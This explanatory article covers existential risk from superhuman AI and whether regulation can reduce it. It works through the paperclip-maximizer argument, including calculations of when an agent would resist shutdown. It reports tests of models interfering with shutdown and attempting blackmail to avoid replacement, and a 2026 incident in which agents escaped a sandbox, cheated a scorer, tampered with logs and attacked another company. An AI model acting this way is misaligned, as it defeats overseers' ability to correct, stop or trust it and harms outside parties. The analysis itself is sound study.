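# Existential risk from smarter-than-human AI, and whether regulation can address it

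## Existential risk, superintelligence and what regulation could mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, especially those more capable than people, could cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about a machine clever enough to design still better machines and said people would need it to stay docile. The idea reached everyday politics in September 2026, when several employees of the leading AI companies said publicly that their industry might kill everyone.

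People who accept the danger disagree about what to do. Some want laws that slow or forbid the most advanced systems. Others think humans can survive only by merging with machines, and still others think no regulation can help. Constitutional lawyers ask who has the power to restrict AI development and what proof they would need to do so.

### The terms

The usual definition of "existential risk" comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applied the term to risks where a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept this idea and added that humanity might survive but stagnate forever, or reach an advanced but badly flawed state. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction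 of humanity's long-term potential. Ord includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a dystopia without escape.

In these definitions, permanence matters more than the number of deaths. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, but Europe recovered, so it was not an existential catastrophe. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be one even if it killed few people.

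Extinction in the strict sense is harder to cause than collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would still need another mechanism to kill all the survivors. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction, rather than permanent disempowerment, therefore has to identify that mechanism.

"Catastrophic" is a much weaker word than "existential." *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, lists more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and a single large hurricane can cost $100 billion. A headline about the chance of an AI catastrophe may well refer to something of this size.

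A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program does not qualify, because it is superhuman at only one thing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not qualify either, because it usually means a system about as good as a capable person across most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how far off both are. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 22.3% thought that AGI already existed and 5.9% thought that superintelligence did. The poll is small, but it suggests that people in the field use both terms loosely.

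Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. In the best-known thought experiment about alignment failure, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips. An aligned system can still cause harm if its user intends harm.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or direct the AI systems that matter. It differs from misalignment because a system with bad goals is still under control if its operators can switch it off. It also differs from existential catastrophe because people might regain control. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". This is an existential claim because it describes the loss as irreversible.

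### Where regulation can act

Regulation covers several quite different instruments, and they act at different moments in the life of an AI system.

| Form | What it requires | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A developer pays for the damage its system causes | After harm; earlier only through the fear of paying |
| Disclosure duties | A developer publishes safety plans and test results, or reports incidents to a public body | Mostly before release and after incidents |
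| Audits | Outsiders inspect the system, its safeguards and the developer's records | Usually before release, sometimes during training |
| Licensing | A developer obtains permission first | Before training or before release, depending on the licence |
| National ban | Nobody in the country may build a specified kind of system | Before training |
| Treaty | States promise one another to apply the same limits at home | Wherever the text sets the limit; for a ban on superintelligence, before training |

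The timing matters much more here than for ordinary products, where it is a matter of cost and convenience. Liability is a reasonable remedy for faulty brakes because an injured driver can sue, and the manufacturer then builds better brakes. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. Liability could help only indirectly, if smaller accidents came first and having to pay damages made developers more careful.

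Rules that apply before release have another gap, because a system can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps. The agents escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations OpenAI invited to investigate, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Nobody died, and the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, but an audit timed to a product launch would not prevent this kind of event.

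Rules that apply before training avoid that gap, but they require officials to decide what to forbid before anyone has a system to examine.

### Removing, lowering, delaying

Whether regulation can "address" the risk depends on what the word means, and people in this debate use it for three things. A little notation keeps them apart. Let *q* be the probability that somebody, at some point, builds a superintelligence, and let *p* be the probability that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The risk from this route is

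risk = *q* × *p*.

Removing the risk means bringing one of the two factors to zero and keeping it there. Keeping *q* at zero requires a ban that holds in every country and never lapses, while keeping *p* at zero requires a guarantee that any superintelligence anyone builds will be safe. A national ban alone can do neither, because other countries remain free to build superintelligence.

Lowering the probability requires much less. Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 80% and *p* is 20%, which makes the risk 16%. Audits that halve *p* would reduce the risk to 8%, and so would an imperfect treaty that halves *q*. Neither would make anyone safe in the ordinary sense, but halving a risk of this kind would be a very large achievement.

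A five-year pause that changes nothing else postpones the 16% risk without reducing it. People gain those five years, which is worth something, but the eventual risk falls only if *p* falls in the meantime, for example because researchers learn how to align such systems. The case for delay therefore depends on how fast safety research progresses. A pause can also raise *p* if only careful developers obey it and careless ones catch up.

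Actual proposals mix these aims. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligent systems, an attempt at removal within one country. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, it would also delay advanced AI by halting development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked that month only for a more moderate pace. The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*), and the president cited the race with China as the reason.

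To show that regulation would be futile, a critic must show that it would not remove the risk, lower it or delay it. If a few laboratories would always evade a ban, the ban cannot remove the risk. But it may still lower *q* if most developers obey it, and it can still cause delay if the evaders are slower than the firms that comply. Similarly, a supporter of regulation who shows that audits would catch some dangerous systems has not shown that humanity would then be safe.

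### How likely informed people think it is

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses that many of the experts who signed were independent of the industry. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also lists industry leaders among the signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. It is now mainly of historical interest, because it marks when concern about extinction from AI became respectable.

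The usual source for numerical estimates of this risk is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016. The newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. For one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

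The median doubled from 5% in the 2023 round to 10%, but the change in opinion was less dramatic than that suggests. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents moves up a step. The mean rose by only about two points, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for 2023.

The spread of the estimates deserves more attention than the middle one. A quarter of the researchers put the probability at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this range that the field cannot agree on anything. The question also covered extinction and disempowerment together, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

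Critics object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined an invitation to the 2023 round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people would exist. Some also suspect that worried researchers answer more often than calm ones. About 10% of those invited to the latest round replied.

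AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fairly good reply to the suspicion about who answers the survey. The invitation does not mention risk, and about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions on extinction annoyed them. Stronger evidence is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. AI Impacts is defending its own work, and the check concerns 2023, when the response rate was 15%. Still, these findings make it hard to attribute the result to a committed minority.

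Dietterich's complaint about framing is harder to dismiss, because the same researchers' forecasts vary widely with the wording. In the latest round, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same chance of all occupations being automatable only by 2098. The survey's organisers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Answers to the risk question varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% for every variant in 2023, but those variants were worded similarly. When another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Researchers could still think a disaster possible while worrying day to day about something else.

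The employees who spoke out in September 2026 generally gave higher figures. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He also said that the risk from present models is low, which many retellings left out. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and called his own number absurdly high. The highest figure is second-hand. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI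 put the chance at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

These figures cannot be averaged, because Hubinger's covers ten years, Williams's covers three and depends on a condition, and Irving named no period. The speakers are also not a representative sample. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed Irving and Nanda for a series, and it says that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. People who join a safety team have usually already decided that there is a danger. But they also see systems that outsiders do not, and the AI Impacts survey probably includes too few of them, because it draws its names from academic venues where the leading companies now publish less.

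These numbers show only that some people who work on AI take extinction seriously, contrary to a once common belief. They do not measure a frequency, as road death figures do, because AI has never caused human extinction and no forecaster has a track record of predicting it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

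*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10% to the AI Impacts question. The models' training text very likely included the published polls, so their agreement with those polls adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

The headline figures also don't measure how much regulation would help. A researcher who answers 10% has already taken into account what governments are likely to do, so a low answer may reflect confidence in future laws and is not an argument against passing them. To measure the value of regulation, one would have to ask the same person for two estimates, one with the rules and one without. The study of 272 experts did this for its lesser kind of catastrophe. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic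 outcome between 2025 and 2030. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five, including the dangerous capabilities of AI systems.

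## The paperclip maximizer and the argument behind it

Much of the worry behind these estimates rests on one line of reasoning, and the standard illustration is a machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) uses the example twice, first to warn readers against expecting humanlike motives in a machine. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence's only goal might be to serve humanity, but it might just as well be to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers gives a machine this goal through a big mistake in designing its goal system, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

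The story has a more ordinary start in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI manages a factory and its final goal is to maximize the output of paperclips. Nobody in the story intends harm, including the AI. But the AI could make more paperclips with the land and energy people use and the matter in their bodies, and people might try to switch it off. Bostrom's point is that an AI's indifference to people is sufficient for catastrophe if the AI is powerful enough.

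The paperclip maximizer should not be taken too literally. According to Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014), Bostrom devised it to expose the habit of picturing a superintelligence as a particularly clever human "math nerd". *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, explains that "paperclips" can stand for any goal quite different from what humans want, including goals too strange for people to describe.

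Bostrom did not at first use the example to argue against building superintelligence. In his 2003 paper, he concludes that the overall risk is probably lowest if people build it "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

### The premises

The argument behind the story has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.
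2. Instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.
3. Difficulty of specification: people do not know how to give a machine a goal that covers everything they care about.
4. Decisive capability: a superintelligence could defeat human attempts to stop it.
5. Conclusion: a superintelligence built with present knowledge would probably act against human survival, and people could not prevent it.

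*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes a further step, in which an AI improves itself so fast that it soon far exceeds human intelligence. The argument doesn't need this step if machines gain decisive capability in some other way, and the next section covers the slower routes to catastrophe. But the argument does rely on an assumption, often unstated, that the system is an agent that chooses its actions by how far they advance a goal.

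Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard statement of the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could excel at all of these and use them to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom claims only that such a mind is possible, so the thesis cannot show that a dangerous machine is likely. It does imply that greater intelligence alone would not guarantee that a machine is good.

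Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more careful objection in 2022. They argued that a machine with enough general intelligence to outwit humanity could also question its own goals, and that a machine that only pursues the goals it has may lack that general intelligence.

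Bostrom answers both objections. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to fully understand them. And a machine able to question its goal would judge any change by the goal it already has. A machine that wants to make paperclips would reject a charitable goal because adopting it would lead to fewer paperclips. This shows that a clever, indifferent machine is possible, but leaves open whether systems that learn from an enormous body of human writing would absorb human values from it.

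The case for instrumental convergence goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In a 2008 lecture, whose transcript he published in 2009 as *AGI-08 Talk*, he asked his audience to imagine a chess robot. If the robot chooses its actions to play better chess, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play while it is off. It also has a reason to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources. Stuart Russell's version in Scientific American uses a robot that fetches coffee, which has the same reason to disable its off switch.

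Bostrom lists five such means. An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal, and one that keeps its present goal will not switch to working towards another. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would each help with nearly any task. He attaches conditions that popular accounts leave out. An agent that cannot gather resources easily may find them not worth the effort, and an agent that faces rivals of similar strength may do better to leave them alone. The thesis therefore applies most strongly to a superintelligence without equals and less strongly to present systems.

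The problem of specifying a goal is usually compared to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food turned to gold too. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make people smile, and which might do so by manipulating their facial muscles. The machine could know that its programmers meant to make people happy, but it would have no reason to pursue that instead of the goal they wrote.

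This premise has changed the most since 2014. One reader of those notes objected that anyone who could make a machine understand "make 10 paperclips" could also make it understand an instruction to leave the rest of the world alone. Language models have largely proved that reader right about understanding, because they usually understand instructions in plain English. The difficulty has moved from wording a goal to training the system to follow it when ignoring it would earn a better score.

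The premise of decisive capability has the least direct evidence, because no superintelligence exists. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that even a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer might talk its keepers into releasing it. Without this premise, the others describe a much smaller problem, because a machine that resists shutdown and fails would be a nuisance or, at worst, cause a disaster that some people would survive.

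### A small calculation

Suppose that an agent ranks outcomes only by how many clips come to exist, and that its operators are about to switch it off. If it accepts, it will have made 1,000 clips. If it resists, it makes 1,000,000 with probability *r*, and otherwise it ends up with none. The expected number of clips from resisting is

*r* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × 0 = 1,000,000*r*.

This is greater than 1,000 whenever *r* is greater than 0.001. The agent therefore resists whenever its chance of success exceeds 0.1%, even though it doesn't fear death or dislike its operators.

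The threshold is low because successful resistance would yield so many clips. If it yielded only 2,000, the agent would need a better than even chance of success. The threshold also depends on the assumption that the millionth clip counts as much as the first. An agent whose score grew with the square root of the number of clips would resist only if its chance of success were above about 3.2%, and one whose score grew roughly with the logarithm would need a chance above about 50%. The agent has a reason to resist in every version, but how reckless it is depends heavily on how its score grows with the number of clips.

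Bostrom argues, using an example of 32 clips, that giving the agent a goal with an end would not solve the problem, because it can never be quite certain that it has finished. Suppose an agent told to make exactly 1,000 clips has made them and is 99.9% sure of the count, and another round of checks would make it 99.99% sure. If checking doesn't use up anything it cares about, it will check again, and then look for better instruments and more computing power to keep checking. Each round adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has no other goal that would give it a reason to stop.

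The bounded goal does make the agent much more cautious about resisting its operators, but it doesn't make the agent indifferent to shutdown. Shutdown would now lower its certainty of meeting the goal by only 0.09 percentage points. If the operators would destroy the clips after a failed act of resistance, the agent resists only when *r* exceeds 0.999 ÷ 0.9999, or about 99.91%. If failure would leave it no worse off than shutdown, it resists whenever *r* is above zero.

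Designers could go further and penalize the agent for the time and energy it uses and the disturbance it causes, so that stopping eventually scores higher than checking. That would end the loop, and Bostrom's wording allows for it, since he says the agent continues only while no alternative has a higher expected score. But the designers would then face the specification problem again, because they would have to set a sensible penalty for every side effect that matters.

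Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2017. In their model, the machine aims at what its operator wants but is unsure what that is. When the operator reaches for the switch, the machine treats this as evidence that its plan is bad and lets the operator proceed. The economist Joshua Gans points out in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018) that the machine defers because its interests mirror the operator's. The result therefore applies only if someone has already built a machine that aims at what people want.

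### Whether machines would behave like this

Critics often object that the whole argument assumes machines will share human nature. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019 that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Evolution gave that drive to some animals because it helped them reproduce. *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), an essay by a law professor who also opposes regulating AI, makes the same point about selfishness. *Superintelligence 12* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says these scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines.

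Pinker's complaint is fair against killer robots in films, and Omohundro invited it when he compared his machine to a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this reason. He observed that most people have no drive to file a tax return, but they do it because failing to would interfere with other things they want. The paperclip maximizer resists for the same kind of reason. Pinker even grants the orthogonality thesis when he says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". But his argument also requires that a machine with a harmless goal would have no use for more resources, and he does not show this.

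McGinnis accepts that an advanced AI might be indifferent to human welfare, but he thinks that indifference is "much more easily cured" than malevolence, since programmers can make the machine weigh human values. LeCun has argued similarly that nobody sensible would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. Both treat specifying the machine's goals as ordinary engineering. McGinnis also allows that a will to power might emerge if developers bred AI systems by making versions compete. Modern developers do not usually do this, but they do use reinforcement learning, a form of selection that makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. It does not guarantee that the system will have the values its programmers intended.

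*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, makes the more technical objection that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the options it searches. A chess program chooses only among chess moves, so it cannot choose to disable a switch. This is correct for chess programs, and Omohundro's robot would have to be a very different machine. The objection is much weaker for agents that can write and run their own code, because their options include much of what a person can do at a computer.

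Language models pose a more fundamental problem for the argument. Developers first train them to predict text and then adjust them towards answers that people or automatic graders score highly. These scores shape the model during training, but the finished model need not represent them or try to increase them. It may be closer to a large collection of habits, some helpful and some odd, that different situations trigger. If such a system has no stable ranking of outcomes, the paperclip maximizer's calculation does not apply to it. Many requests also have a natural end, and a model asked to translate a letter normally stops when the translation is done.

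In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agree that nobody gives these systems a chosen quantity to maximize, but they think this makes matters worse. Developers grow such a system without understanding the result, and training on long, difficult tasks favours whatever keeps steering towards success. The preferences that emerge only have to correlate with high scores during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the human taste for sweetness, which evolved because sugar supplied energy, and which people now satisfy with sweeteners that supply almost none. They argue that an AI with a jumble of such preferences would still have a use for more matter and energy, and that it would be an unlikely coincidence if the future it preferred contained living people.

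With this reply, the argument no longer depends on a single fixed goal, but it does depend on a factual claim about what training produces. The paperclip case was mostly logic, since the behaviour follows from the goal. The analogy with evolution supports only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. It shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a taste for another. But people also kept much of what evolution selected for, including love of their children, so imperfect training might likewise leave much of the intended goal in place. The main disagreement is over whether that would be enough, and neither side can settle it by reasoning alone.

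### Gans's cautious paperclip machine

Gans accepts nearly all the premises and tries to show that they are self-defeating. His model is an economy without property rights, in which each agent has a level of power and can take everything from any weaker agent. The paperclip AI starts with no power. If each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses, the AI should keep gaining power until it is stronger than the strongest human and then take everything, which is the standard catastrophe in economic terms.

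Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI must therefore decide whether to switch on a more powerful AI that has a different goal and would use many resources, which is the same problem humans face with the paperclip AI. The specialist would take all of the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power, so no paperclips would be made. Without the specialist, the paperclip AI can make at least some, so it never switches the specialist on. It gets its materials by trade instead, which leaves humans no worse off.

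The result follows from the model's assumptions, but they are strong. One is that the specialist is certain to turn on its creator. Gans argues that a specialist unsure whether its work is finished would go on gathering power, but that makes betrayal likely rather than certain. Suppose the paperclip AI would make 1,000 clips alone and 1,000,000 with a loyal specialist. It would then take the gamble of creating one at any chance of loyalty above 0.1%, as it did with shutdown.

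The paperclip AI might also avoid the gamble of building a power-seeking system. Gans acknowledges that the problem returns if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, and he leaves open whether it can. Omohundro's chess robot could also run more copies of itself with the same goal. People might also build the power-seeking system themselves, in which case the paperclip AI's caution would not help.

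Gans's reassurance also requires alignment to be so hard that even a superintelligence cannot align its successor with its own goals. If so, human engineers are unlikely to align the first superintelligence, and safety would depend on that machine being as weak at the start as the model assumes. Gans says the paper is "not so much a call for complacency" as a list of conditions under which people could relax a little.

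### Tests for self-preservation

In 2025, researchers began to report behaviour that looked like that of Omohundro's chess robot. Palisade Research gave language models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even though their instructions told them not to. In the most extreme condition, one model did so in 97% of runs.

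Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already examined an earlier version of the experiment and proposed a more mundane explanation. The models were told both to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, and they may have prioritized the wrong instruction. When the researchers stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. Palisade's later, larger study also found that the wording mattered a great deal, but it did not find that clear instructions always stopped the resistance.

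The mundane explanation does not entirely rule out this behavior as evidence for instrumental convergence, which never required a wish to live. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its math problems is doing what the argument predicts. But the argument also predicts that an agent committed to its goal would keep resisting after a clear order to stop, perhaps less openly. A model that complies once the order is clear therefore looks more like an assistant that misunderstood its instructions than a paperclip maximizer.

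Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment", also from 2025, put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This may mean that it behaves worse when it believes the stakes are real.

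Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute published a general criticism of such work that year. They compared it with the research of the 1960s and 1970s on teaching language to apes, when scientists who hoped for a striking result read too much into a few anecdotes. Summerfield's group found the same weaknesses in studies of scheming AI: too few control conditions, vague hypotheses, and words such as "wants" and "pretends" where a plain description would do. Better controls, such as the comparison between clear and unclear shutdown instructions, can fix these faults. The tests of 2025 show mainly that models can produce self-preserving behaviour in situations designed to elicit it. They provide little evidence of how often it would arise unprompted, and newer systems have since replaced the models involved.

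### The Hugging Face incident

The attack of July 2026 is better evidence in one respect, because nobody set it up to find out whether AI systems would seek power. OpenAI was running its agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which contained mistakes that made them impossible to solve legitimately. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

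The agents found a way to communicate through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Greenblatt's summary for Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the exercises. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it, including by trying to tamper with the logs. The attack on Hugging Face was part of this effort.

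OpenAI's own technical report also appeared in August. The attack ran from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible only on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

Of the four premises, the difficulty of specifying goals has the clearest support. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but the agents pursued a passing score, and that ordinary goal led them to harm an outside company.

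The agents' behavior also gives some support to instrumental convergence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview that September that the agents did many things for broad, opportunistic reasons, without a specific idea of how each would help them cheat. For instance, they worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group. This is resource-seeking in Bostrom's sense, and no one had instructed them to do it. Self-preservation was less evident, and some agents even gave up their own environments to pass information to others. Bostrom had predicted something similar in 2012, when he wrote that software that exists in many copies has less reason to protect any one copy than to protect the goal they share.

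The incident does not establish Omohundro's general law that nearly every capable system would behave this way. These agents were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what they had been asked to do, and they did not all respond alike. A passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* describes one agent that judged the operation malicious and refused to take part. The incident also does not demonstrate decisive capability. The agents evaded one company's controls for some days, but they did not prevent people from discovering or stopping the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators nevertheless calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last. That is a judgement about how fast capabilities will grow, and the incident alone cannot support it.

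Much also depends on why the agents acted as they did. They may have worked out that access and information would be useful, as the theory of instrumental convergence supposes. Or earlier training may have rewarded cheating and made it a habit, which developers could perhaps remove by changing the training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants outsiders to examine, along with whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with much deeper access than companies now give.

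## Gradual loss of control, and the case that AI is ordinary technology

The paperclip story is one of several accounts of how AI could end or cripple humanity, and each account calls for different laws. If a single system could outwit everyone soon after its developer switched it on, governments would have to impose controls on AI developers before or during training. Such controls would do little if people lost their influence over decades to systems that each worked as intended. They could even do harm if AI is more like electricity than like a rival species, because they would hold back a useful technology to prevent an unlikely disaster.

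People could also use an obedient AI as a weapon, even if it had no goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as a separate route to extinction and cite a 2022 experiment in which an AI system for designing medicines generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the paperclip story an example of "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or does permanent damage. She contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant effect.

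Her account has four stages. A disturbance starts, perhaps as a fault in one AI model. It spreads because other systems rely on that model's output, and it grows as their errors feed back into one another. Past some threshold, the whole network changes abruptly, much as glass shatters under increasing pressure.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Forged video and text have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens ever more closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it unable to absorb the next shock. If she is right, laws on privacy, forged media and the security of household devices also reduce existential risk, and people who work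 on present harms have more in common with those who fear extinction than either group usually thinks.

The weak point in Kasirzadeh's argument is the claim that the damage would be permanent. Societies have recovered from plagues and world wars, and she needs to explain why they would not recover from this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's feedback loops only make things worse, although alarmed citizens and governments would also push back. Kasirzadeh's diagram does include temporary recoveries, but it assumes that the overall trend is towards fragility. Whether repairs would keep pace with the damage is an empirical question that a thought experiment cannot answer.

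### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that could happen even while the economy is booming. People would lose their influence because companies and governments no longer needed them. No AI system would have to seize power or even want it.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for more than a century. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can often ignore them as a result.

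Pensioners are some evidence against this claim. They do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so political rights can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. But Norwegian pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state does need, and who expect to grow old themselves. Their position is weak evidence of how a state would treat a population it did not need at all.

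The next step is that AI replaces people in nearly all work, including management. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved into others, but a sufficiently general AI could do those too. A firm that has people check every decision would lose business to one that doesn't. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and obey labour laws for people but not for software. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn it.

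Economists' standard objection is that people could still specialise in the work where AI's advantage over them is smallest. This principle of comparative advantage implies that people would have something to sell, but it does not guarantee that they would earn enough to live on.

People could become richer and still lose out. Suppose the economy grows 50-fold while the share of income that goes to people falls from 100% to 4%. Their income doubles, because 50 × 4% = 2, but AI-run businesses now direct 96% of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If those businesses then bid up the price of land and energy until food and housing cost three times as much, people can buy only two-thirds as much food and housing as before. In absolute disempowerment, this goes so far that people struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich economy.

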